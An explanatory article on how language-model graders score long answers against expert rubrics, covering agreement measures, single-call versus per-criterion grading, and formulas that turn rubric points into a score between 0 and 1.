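# Rubric-based automated scoring of long answers by language models: how points become an accuracy-like score

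## What is rubric-based automated scoring, and why is it used for long answers?

Rubric-based automated scoring uses a language model to mark long written answers, which usually come from another language model. Experts first list what a good answer to the question should contain and which faults it should avoid, and they attach points to each item. The marking model then decides whether each item applies to the answer. A program adds up the points for the items that apply and divides the total by a maximum. The result is a fraction of the maximum points, although it looks like a percentage of correct answers.

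Suppose the question is "Why does bread dough rise?" and a baker has written three lines to mark it by.

| Line | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide | +6 |
| Explains that gluten traps the gas | +4 |
| Contains a false statement about yeast | −3 |

A model answers: "Yeast feeds on the sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide, which puffs up the dough. Extra salt makes the yeast work faster." The first line of the rubric applies and earns 6 points. The answer doesn't mention gluten, so the second line earns nothing. Salt slows yeast, so the third line also applies and deducts 3 points. The total is 3 out of 10 points, or 0.3. This score is the share of available points left after the deduction, not the percentage of the answer that is true or of questions the model got right. A baker who had given the first line 9 points and the second line 1 would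 have scored the same answer 0.6.

The baker's list is a *rubric*. Each line is a *criterion*, a statement that an answer either satisfies or does not, though some rubrics allow degrees. An answer gains points for satisfying a positive criterion and loses points for containing the fault listed in a negative one. The model that applies the rubric is the *grader* (papers also call it a judge, autograder or verifier), and its decision on one criterion, usually "met" or "not met", is a *verdict*. The 0.3 is the *rubric score*. *Accuracy*, by contrast, is the share of questions a model gets right when each answer is either right or wrong.

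### Why the older methods struggle with long answers

Multiple choice is the easiest way to test a language model, since a program can mark it by comparing letters, but the right answer is already among the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test with ten options per question, it scored 41 percent, where guessing would score 10. This proves that the options alone contain clues to the answer, though, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, not that a model which also sees the question relies on those clues. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, gives a similar reason for the UK AI Security Institute's preference for open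 questions: models can reach the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. Picking an answer also seems to be a different skill from writing one. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but not at all on essays.

In exact matching, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options, and a program checks whether the text is identical to a stored reference answer. This works when only one string is correct, as with a date or a surname, but not for a question like why dough rises, because hardly any two good explanations share the same wording. Another method is to measure how much the answer resembles the reference, but Nagl reports that on legal summaries, experts' scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, a standard measure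 of word overlap. A much better method is to have a language model decide whether the answer means the same as the reference. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching, and in their tests it agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

There is little reason to write a rubric for a question with one short answer. But answer matching requires a response that, as a whole, either is or is not equivalent to the reference, and long answers are seldom like that. Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset* that one long answer can be correct in one part, half right in another and irrelevant in a third, so no single label fits it.

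Pairwise comparison is a more serious alternative to rubric scoring. The marker reads two answers and picks the better one, and many such choices yield a ranking. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they put a value on one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys judge answers to 30 legal tasks, both by pairwise comparison and with rubrics. A model had written answers to each task at three intended levels of quality, and the study tested whether the attorneys' judgments recovered that order. On a scale where 1 means the intended order and 0 means no relation to it, pairwise choices averaged 0.908 and rubric scores 0.150. The pairwise choices also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

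This is a poor result for rubrics and should worry anyone who wants to use them to rank models, though the gap may overstate the problem. It shrinks to 0.669 against 0.542 when each judgment is counted separately. Nagl adds that prompting for quality levels raises or lowers every aspect of an answer together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric detects those differences.

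A pairwise comparison doesn't show how good either answer is. The bread answer might win every comparison only because the other answers are worse, and its rank depends on which answers it is compared with. Someone who wants to know whether a model's medical advice is good enough has to score answers one at a time, which *RealMath-Eval* (2026) calls pointwise scoring. There is some evidence for using yes-or-no criteria to do this. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), a study of models that assess web pages, pairwise comparison worked better overall, but a rubric of binary checks beat a multi-point scale when pages were scored one at a time.

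The last alternative is to have experts read everything. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found this too expensive and too slow for their questions, which draw answers of 100 to 400 words and for which they typically collect five answers each. Experts also don't agree very well without a rubric. In a German mock law exam that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale with a maximum of 18.

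With a rubric, experts do their work once for each question instead of grading every answer. *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark (a standard set of test questions), paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per task for a reference answer and rubric, with three experts on each task. Once the rubric is written, grading each answer costs only the language model's computing time.

### From essay marking to rubric benchmarks

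Teachers used rubrics long before language models existed. A holistic rubric gives one overall grade, while an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adds a third type, the atomic rubric. Each criterion in an atomic rubric, such as the baker's, is a minimal yes-or-no proposition.

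Automated marking developed separately. In 1966 Ellis Page, an American educational researcher, argued that computers could score essays, and his Project Essay Grade followed within two years. Commercial systems arrived in the late 1990s. The classic programs measured surface features, such as the number of words or subordinate clauses, and fitted a formula linking them to the grades of hand-marked essays. They did not check whether the statements in an essay were true.

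RiceChem, a dataset from Sonkar and colleagues, combines the two traditions. It holds 1,264 student answers to four college chemistry questions, averaging about 120 words each. Teaching assistants had marked the answers true or false on 27 criteria, each worth a set number of points. The researchers then trained language models to decide whether an answer implies a criterion, one pair at a time. The original marking sheets also had columns for errors, but the researchers kept only the positive criteria, as *Autorubric* (2026), which reuses the data, notes.

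The best model got 86.8 percent of the verdicts right. On average, the criterion-by-criterion method was 9.2 percent more accurate than predicting the total score directly, though some of that gain may arise because a yes or no is easier to predict than a whole number from 0 to 8. Accuracy dropped to between 61 and 69 percent on a question absent from the training data. This matters more, because a grader that needs hundreds of marked answers for each new question saves little work. Large general-purpose models can apply a rubric they have never seen before, which made the method practical for benchmarks.

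Many rubric-based benchmarks appeared in quick succession in 2025 and 2026, and Chen and colleagues list a selection of 28. PRBench covers law and finance with 19,356 criteria, and PaperBench breaks the task of reproducing machine-learning papers into 8,316 items. Harvey LAB, another law benchmark, has more than 1,200 tasks, each with a rubric written by hand, according to *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026).

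Rubrics differ in how they award points. *FinProBench* (2026) has 38 to 49 yes-or-no criteria for each finance task, typically including three penalties. *ICBCBench* (2026), also in finance, divides 100 points among 12 to 16 sub-dimensions, and the grader decides how many points each one earns. *ExecRubrics* (2026) observes that most rubrics are weighted sums of checklist items written in ordinary language. A person or model still has to judge whether an answer "does not overstate certainty", and two careful readers can disagree.

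### HealthBench

The best-known of these benchmarks is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending where the model being tested must reply. For these conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or just under ten per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed.

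Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the benchmark, illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. Four positive criteria cover the reason for insulin (5 points), safety monitoring (7), the fear of needles (6) and the advice to consult a professional about doses (4). Two negative criteria subtract 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. The sample answer meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one, so it earns 22 of 22 points and a score of 1.0. The score covers only these criteria, so a physician might still be able to improve the answer.

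Each HealthBench criterion also belongs to one of five "axes". The largest is completeness, which covers how thorough an answer is and accounts for 39 percent of the criteria. Accuracy, which covers whether the answer's statements are true, accounts for 33 percent, context awareness for 16 percent, communication quality for 8 percent and instruction following for 4 percent. The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health and responding under uncertainty.

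The HealthBench Hard subset contains 1,000 difficult conversations, and the HealthBench Consensus subset contains 3,671 conversations, which are scored only on 34 criteria for critical behaviours that several physicians agreed on.

### Reliability, validity and how to measure agreement

Any such score can fail to be reliable or valid. It is *reliable* if it changes little across graders, runs and days. It is *valid* for a given use if it reflects the intended skill rather than something irrelevant, such as length or polish. A rubric that gave one point per hundred words would be perfectly reliable but have almost no validity, because it would measure only length. Yang and colleagues caution about a less obvious case, in which raters may agree closely because they all respond to the same surface cues.

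Most evidence about graders comes from measuring their agreement with qualified people, whose verdicts or scores are called the *expert reference*. Researchers report this agreement in several ways, and the choice matters a good deal. Suppose an expert marks eight criteria as met and two as not met. Grader A agrees with the expert on seven of the eight and one of the two. Grader B marks all ten as met without reading the answer.

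| Measure | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of verdicts on which the two sides coincide, and it cannot tell these graders apart.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is calculated from how often each side marks "met" and "not met". Grader A and the expert both mark "met" 80 percent of the time, so they would agree by chance in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of cases. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. For Grader B, chance agreement is 80 percent, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

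Percent agreement and kappa can differ greatly when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to medical records. On one item they agreed 97 percent of the time, but a multi-rater version of kappa was 0.027.

*Macro F1* gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", however rare one of them is. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of verdict. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the grader's verdicts of that kind that the expert shares) and recall (the fraction of the expert's verdicts of that kind that the grader also gives). Grader A scores 0.875 for "met" and 0.5 for "not met", while Grader B scores 0.89 and 0. HealthBench uses macro F1 to check graders against physicians.

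*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing grades, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Suppose an expert grades four answers 0, 1, 2 and 2, where 2 is fully correct. One grader gives 0, 1, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2 and 0. Both agree with the expert on three of the four answers, but with squared distances alpha is 0.82 for the first grader and 0.42 for the second. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer alpha for this reason, because their grades are ordered from incorrect to partially correct to correct.

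The last two measures compare whole scores rather than single verdicts. *Rank correlation*, often Spearman's, is 1 when the grader and the expert put the answers in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. *Normalised mean absolute error* is the average distance between their scores, divided by the length of the scale. If an expert gives three answers 9, 7 and 4 points out of 10 and a grader gives them 6, 4 and 1, the rank correlation is 1, but the normalised error is 0.3. This grader ranks the answers correctly but could fail some that should pass if there is a pass mark. The error can also be low when the order is wrong. If the expert gives two answers 7.0 and 7.2 and the grader gives them 7.2 and 7.0, the normalised error is only 0.02, although the order is reversed.

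## How does a grader judge an answer against a rubric?

The most disputed choice in rubric grading is whether the grader should see the criteria one at a time or all together. The evidence that one at a time is better is mixed, partly because most tests change something else as well. Many people assume it is better because each judgment is then simpler.

### Writing the criteria

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a paper on a benchmark of reasoning problems from Meta, gives four rules for criteria. A criterion should be atomic, like each line of the baker's rubric. It should also be self-contained, so that the grader can judge it without a reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" is self-contained, but "Calculates the length of side AB" isn't, because the grader would have to work out the length. Criteria should be mutually exclusive, so that the same content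 can't earn points twice, and collectively exhaustive, so that they cover everything in an ideal answer.

The baker's rubric breaks the second rule. Its criterion "Contains a false statement about yeast" relies on the grader to recognize that salt slows yeast, and a grader that gets this wrong will miss the mistake. "States that salt speeds up yeast" would be safer, but it covers only that one mistake, and the baker can't foresee every mistake. Positive criteria are easier to make self-contained because the expert knows in advance what a good answer contains.

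Each problem in the Meta benchmark took about 11 hours of work, including the reference answer, the rubric and the reviews. Patel and colleagues also tried the rubrics on several graders and rewrote criteria that repeatedly received low confidence. That is a sensible way to find ambiguous wording, but confident graders can still be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a related procedure that uses no human verdicts and rewrites the parts of a rubric on which graders disagree. Afterwards, the graders agreed more with each other but no more with people than before.

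### From prompt to verdict

*Autorubric* describes an open-source program for rubric grading that follows a typical procedure. The prompt opens with fixed instructions that define "met" and "not met", followed by the criterion, the question and the answer. It can also include a few sample answers with their correct verdicts. In a test on RiceChem's chemistry answers, adding five samples raised the share of correct verdicts from 78.0 to 80.7 percent, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 others wrong.

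The grader replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with a verdict and a one- or two-sentence explanation that cites evidence from the answer. For the bread answer and the gluten criterion, the verdict would be "not met" and the explanation might be that the answer never mentions gluten. Explanations help people spot bad verdicts and badly worded criteria. *Autorubric* cautions that they don't necessarily reveal how the grader reached its decision, because a model can produce a plausible justification afterward.

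The grader may also reply "cannot assess". The user decides in advance whether the program leaves the criterion out or counts it as zero, partial credit or a failure. This choice can change the score a lot. If the grader returned "cannot assess" for gluten and the program left that criterion out, the maximum would fall from 10 points to 6, and the bread answer's score would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Technical faults can have a similar effect. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that three of their requests returned nothing usable and that the software recorded them as "not met".

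Some graders return a number instead of a yes or no. In the Meta benchmark, the grader gives each criterion a score and a confidence, both from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies the two before averaging. A criterion with a score of 1 and a confidence of 0.7 therefore contributes 0.7. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probabilities that the grader assigns to each possible reply. If the grader gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the criterion scores 0.8.

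After the grader gives its verdicts, ordinary code adds up the points, which avoids arithmetic mistakes. Anyone, including the baker, can also change the points later and recalculate every score from the stored verdicts without grading the answers again.

### Repeating the grading and using several graders

A grader can return different verdicts to identical requests. Developers usually set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, but verdicts can still change. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the requests for about a tenth of their answers. At temperature zero, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 7.4 percent of its verdicts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 12.1 percent.

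One remedy is to grade each answer several times, or with several models, and combine the results. The program can take a majority vote for yes-or-no verdicts and the median for marks on a scale, since a single unusual mark has little effect on the median. *Autorubric* also offers a stricter rule, which counts a criterion as met only if all graders mark it as met, and a looser rule, which requires only one grader to do so. Patel and colleagues instead collect five answers to each problem from the tested model, which mainly averages out chance variation in the answers rather than in the grading.

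A majority vote of several graders can be more accurate than a single grader if their mistakes differ. Suppose three graders are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 89.6 percent. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right 80 percent of the time, so the extra calls don't improve accuracy.

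Real graders seem to be closer to the second case. *Autorubric* reports a test on 80 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Combining three or five runs of Gemini 3 Flash raised its agreement with the reference labels by at most 1.1 percentage points, and doing the same with GPT-5.4 nano lowered its agreement by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A panel of three different models matched 57.1 percent of the labels, compared with 60.4 percent for Gemini alone, but the panel included a small Llama model that matched only 19.4 percent. Each set-up was tested only once, so the small differences could be noise.

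Rao and Callison-Burch found similar results with stronger models. The median of three graders never beat the best single grader by a statistically clear margin, and when one grader was wrong, another gave the same wrong verdict more often than chance would explain. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because nobody knows which grader is best until experts have checked some verdicts. On a set of essays by English learners, where graders had to hit the exact level on a five-level scale, the best grader was right 29.8 percent of the time, the other two 14.1 and 15.0 percent, and the median about 17 percent. A panel therefore gives some protection against picking a bad grader, but it does not improve on the accuracy of the best one.

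### One call or many

There are three main ways to give a grader a rubric. The table shows how many calls each one takes to grade one answer against a rubric of ten criteria.

| Design | What the grader returns | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call | One verdict each time | 10 |
| Whole rubric in one call | Ten verdicts | 1 |
| Single overall mark | One number | 1 |

The argument for using a separate call for each criterion comes from research on human markers, who are prone to a halo effect. A marker who likes one aspect of an essay tends to give its other aspects higher marks. A grader that sees only one criterion can't carry over an impression from the others, but it can still form an overall impression of the answer because it reads the whole answer every time.

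A grader that gives a single overall mark has to weigh the criteria itself. This is simple and takes little compute, but the mark doesn't show which criteria the answer failed, and nobody can change the weights afterwards. Asking for a verdict on each criterion, all in one call, shows which ones the answer failed.

Grading one model on HealthBench with a separate call for each criterion takes nearly ten times as many requests as using one call per conversation. A panel of three graders triples that number.

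Grading each criterion in a separate call raises the cost much less than it raises the number of requests. Rao and Callison-Burch graded 1,021 answers both ways, which took 1,021 requests with the whole rubric at once and 5,003 with one criterion per call. The cost rose from $1.01 to $1.84 with GPT-5.6 Luna, from $11.52 to $20.59 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from $3.40 to $4.18 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They think the main reason the increase is so small is that a grader has to reason and write about each criterion either way, and output is expensive. Some providers also charge less for opening instructions that many requests share.

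Most of these answers were short, though. Each separate call resends the full answer, which would matter far more for a record of an AI agent's work, because such a record can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for).

### RAND's test of five methods

The best-known evidence against splitting comes from the research organisation RAND. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods, using five models as graders and four sets of answers that experts had already scored.

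In the single-rubric method, the grader reads the whole rubric in one call and gives one overall mark. In the list-of-items method, it judges one criterion per call and a program adds up the verdicts. In criteria decomposition, a model breaks an existing rubric into criteria and sub-criteria, and an algorithm then adjusts their weights to fit 85 artificial answers. The other two methods change the wording of the prompt. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. DSPy is software that automatically searches for a prompt that works better on artificial answers.

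The four sets were 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench, 48 long answers to specialist biology questions (BioTAQ) and 70 records of AI agents attempting biology tasks (TwistDNA). Dev and colleagues tried decomposition only on the essays and HarmBench, and the list of items only on the two biology sets. They measured the normalised mean absolute error between grader and experts, so lower numbers are better. In each cell below, the first figure is for the single rubric and the second is for the split version.

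| Grader | Essays, decomposed | HarmBench, decomposed | BioTAQ, item by item | TwistDNA, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
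| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |

Decomposition increased the error in all ten comparisons, and on HarmBench it more than doubled the error of GPT-4.1. Using separate rubric items had mixed results. On BioTAQ, where a rubric can have up to 22 items, it helped the three smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku most of all, and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. That is plausible for BioTAQ, but the same small models did worse with separate items on TwistDNA.

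Rewriting the prompt could also increase error. On HarmBench, metaprompting raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436 and DSPy raised it to 0.469, although DSPy left GPT-4.1 mini's error almost unchanged at 0.116. The artificial answers may have been too different from the real ones.

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. Their headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is relative to weaker graders, such as the older open model Prometheus. Those graders also used a single rubric, so the figure doesn't measure the advantage over splitting. In a small pilot, GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also had a lower error on the essays than three office assistants without special training in writing. On BioTAQ, it did not clearly differ from three research assistants with little background in biology. It cost less than a thousandth as much as these human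 markers.

The results in the table may not generalise. Two of the sets are small, and the 95 percent confidence intervals just touch even for the largest gain from splitting, which was for Claude 3.5 Haiku on BioTAQ. Each method ran once per model. Four of the five models come from OpenAI, and all five are now old. None is a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before it answers. RAND excluded reasoning models because they cost more and their results are harder to reproduce, but they are now common as graders.

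The decomposition results are also hard to interpret because decomposition and the single rubric used different criteria, weights and ways of reaching the total. Any of these differences could be responsible when the error goes up.

### Splitting the judgment and recombining the parts

A split rubric can give the wrong score because the grader gets verdicts wrong, or because the points add up to something the expert didn't mean even when every verdict is right. Suppose the baker reads the bread answer and feels that it deserves half marks, because the remark about salt has little to do with the question. If the rubric gives 0.3 when every verdict is correct, a better grader would not remove the error of 0.2.

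This may partly explain the result on HarmBench. Whether a model complied with a harmful request is nearly a yes-or-no question, but a weighted sum of many partial judgments can easily fall in between.

When many verdicts are added up, mistakes can also cancel. Suppose a grader gets 15 percent of verdicts wrong on a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria. If the mistakes are independent and equally likely to add or remove credit, the standard deviation of the error in the total score is √(0.15 ÷ 10), or about 0.12. If every mistake instead gives credit that the answer didn't earn, the score is 0.15 too high on average. Adding more criteria reduces the random error in the first case but not the average error in the second.

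Rao and Callison-Burch come closest to isolating the effect of separate calls. They used identical criteria in both designs, asked for a verdict on each criterion, and compared those verdicts, rather than total scores, with human ones. Three reasoning models each graded nine sets of answers, giving 27 comparisons. The two designs were equally accurate to within five percentage points in 16 comparisons, and seven were inconclusive. The other four showed statistically clear differences, two in each direction. Seeing the whole rubric raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash by about six points each on the learner essays, but lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on a set of long explanatory answers and Gemini's by 4.5 points on a set of chatbot replies.

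Two of the nine sets, RiceChem and HealthBench, consist entirely of yes-or-no criteria, and all six comparisons on them fell in the "equally accurate" group. Separate calls therefore seem to offer little benefit for ordinary checklists and current models. But these rubrics had at most eight criteria per answer, so the result may not hold for much longer rubrics, such as FinProBench's.

Two grading designs can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. Switching from one design to the other changed 24.3 percent of Luna's verdicts, 11.6 percent of Gemini's and 22.6 percent of DeepSeek's, while repeating the same whole-rubric request changed 13.8, 7.4 and 12.1 percent. The runs of the two designs were eight days apart, so unannounced updates to the models may account for some of the difference. Even so, anyone who compares two models by their rubric scores should grade both the same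 way.

Older graders benefited more from separate calls. Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on school essays and on InfoBench, which tests how well models follow instructions. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Separate calls gave higher agreement than a single call on 12 of 13 essay criteria with Llama, but on only 8 with GPT-4o. Adding three sample essays and some background to the separate calls improved GPT-4o's agreement on all 13 criteria. On word choice in one set of essays, for example, it rose from 0.452 to 0.554.

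The difference was much larger on InfoBench. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.464 when it answered each yes-or-no question in a separate call and 0.167 when it answered them all at once. With all the questions in one call, the graders were strongly biased towards "yes", a one-sided error that doesn't cancel out.

A single overall mark did better than either, at 0.536, but this doesn't clearly support RAND's position, because Huynh and colleagues compared overall marks with people's overall marks and yes-or-no answers with people's yes-or-no answers. The same experts had rated each output in both ways, and the share of questions they answered with "yes" agreed with their own overall marks at only 0.53 to 0.55. A grader that copied the experts' yes-or-no answers perfectly would therefore predict their overall marks no better than that. The loss occurs when the answers are combined into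 one score. One likely reason is that the share of "yes" answers treats all questions as equally important, which the experts presumably didn't.

If the formula is the weak point, the grader could combine the marks itself. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) tried this with pairwise comparisons. The grader marked both answers on every criterion and then, in the same reply, said which answer was better overall. On writing tasks, kappa with human judges rose to 0.79, from 0.49 for a plain comparison without criteria. However, nobody can trace such a verdict back to a fixed set of points.

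*PrismaCoder* (2026) reports an even larger improvement from a rubric for grading computer code. Three graders scored 100 samples. Their agreement with human raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.30 and 0.51 when they gave one overall score without the rubric, and between 0.86 and 0.92 when they used it. However, the human raters also switched to the rubric, so some of the gain probably comes from people agreeing on what to look for. The figures are therefore better evidence for having a rubric than for any particular way of presenting it to a grader.

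### What the grader splits

Which text the grader breaks into parts also matters. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave graders a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left something out counted as partly supported. Every design used a single call, so the number of calls can't explain the differences between designs.

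In one design, the grader judged the candidate answer as a whole. In another, it split the candidate answer into separate claims and looked for each one in the reference answer. In a third, it split the reference answer into parts and checked whether the candidate answer covered each one. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on three sets of 400 answers.

| What the grader splits | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
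|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| The candidate answer | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| The reference answer | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |

The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, and checking the candidate answer claim by claim finds them well. With two of the other graders, this method was clearly better than judging the answer as a whole. The faulty answers in ASQA and QAMPARI are correct but incomplete, and a grader that lists only the candidate's claims has no list of what is missing. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised 16 percent of the incomplete answers this way, but 87 percent when it split the reference answer into claims instead. Grading against the split reference used only 28 percent more tokens than judging the answer as a whole.

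A rubric of positive criteria is much like a reference answer that an expert has already split into separate points. These results therefore suggest that checklists help graders detect omissions they could easily miss when judging by overall impression. However, the ASQA test favours this method, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping only the first half of the items in the benchmark's full answer.

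The ranking of grading methods can depend on whether an omission counts against an answer. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all of them ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. One gave the date on which the 13th Amendment to the US constitution was ratified, while the reference also covered its passage, and Zhang accepted it as fully supported. Under these more lenient labels, splitting the reference went from the best method for every grader to the worst, and splitting the candidate came out ahead by one or two answers. The graders' verdicts were the same under both sets of labels, so the reversal came only from the change in what counted as a good answer. Sixty answers and one person's opinion can't settle which method is better in general.

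## How are the points turned into a score between 0 and 1?

Benchmarks add up and divide the points in different ways, and the same verdicts can give 0.18 under one convention and 0.44 under another.

### Two formulas

Let wᵢ be the points attached to criterion i, with a minus sign for a negative criterion. Let vᵢ be 1 if the verdict is "met" and 0 if not, so a fault that the answer contains counts as 1. Three totals go into the formulas:

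- S = Σ wᵢvᵢ, the signed sum, which is the points the answer earned minus the penalties it triggered.
- P, the sum of all positive points in the rubric, whether or not the answer earned them.
- N, the total size of all penalties in the rubric, written as a positive number.

HealthBench, the law and finance benchmark described in *PRBench* (2025), and the benchmark for research reports in *ResearchRubrics* (2025) all score an answer as S ÷ P. The denominator leaves out the penalties because, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains, the best an answer can do on a negative criterion is to avoid the fault, which adds nothing to S. P is therefore the highest total an answer can reach.

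The other common formula is (S + N) ÷ (P + N). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the reward for training a model, but writes it differently. An answer gets the points of every positive criterion it meets plus the size of every penalty it avoids, and this total is divided by the sum of all the rubric's points with the minus signs removed. The penalties avoided equal N minus the penalties triggered, so the numerator equals S + N. Because S lies between −N and P, the score always lies between 0 and 1. We call it the full-range score because 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best.

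The HealthBench example about the woman who is afraid of insulin has criteria worth +5, +7, +6, +4, −8 and −2, so P is 22 and N is 10. Suppose an answer explains why she needs insulin (+5) and how to monitor her blood sugar (+7). It doesn't address her fear of needles or tell her to ask a professional about doses, and it includes a made-up test result (−8). Then S is 5 + 7 − 8 = 4. The table compares this answer with three others.

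| Answer | S | S ÷ P | (S + N) ÷ (P + N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every positive criterion, no faults | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Meets the first two, invents a test result | 4 | 4/22 = 0.18 | 14/32 = 0.44 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 10/32 = 0.31 |
| Meets nothing, contains both faults | −10 | −0.45 | 0 |

Both formulas rank the four answers in the same order. This is true for any set of answers to a single question, because the full-range score rises linearly with S ÷ P. In this rubric, it equals 0.31 + 0.69 × (S ÷ P).

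But the line is different for every rubric because it depends on the size of the penalties, so the ranking of two models can change when a benchmark averages over many questions. Suppose a benchmark has two questions with 10 positive points each, and only the second has penalties, which total 30 points. Model A ends up with 5 points on each question, and model B ends up with 7 on the first and 2 on the second.

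| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| S ÷ P, question 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| S ÷ P, question 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average of S ÷ P | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Full-range score, question 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Full-range score, question 2 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Average full-range score | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Model A scores higher than model B under S ÷ P but lower under the full-range score. On the second question, the penalties widen the range of possible points so much that A's 3-point lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.075.

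The choice of formula often matters less in training. Mahmoud and colleagues train with GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same number therefore doesn't change the result, so S ÷ P would train the model in the same way. In their training data, every criterion has positive points, so N is 0 and the two formulas are identical.

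### What an empty answer scores

An empty answer earns no points and normally incurs no penalties. It scores 0 by S ÷ P, but N ÷ (P + N) on the full-range scale, because it avoids every fault. This full-range score is 0.31 for the insulin question and 0.75 for the second question in the table above. A full-range score of 0.75 could therefore come from a decent answer to one question or an empty answer to another. Anyone who publishes full-range scores should include the empty-answer score beside them.

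Simple counts of correct criteria have the same weakness. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of research tasks with 3,934 criteria, 415 of them negative. Besides a weighted score, it reports a pass rate, which is the share of criteria that an answer passes. An answer passes a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes, so an empty answer would get a pass rate of roughly 11 percent. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark on spreadsheet workbooks, avoids this by ranking models only by how often their attempts meet every criterion. An empty answer always fails because each rubric demands some content.

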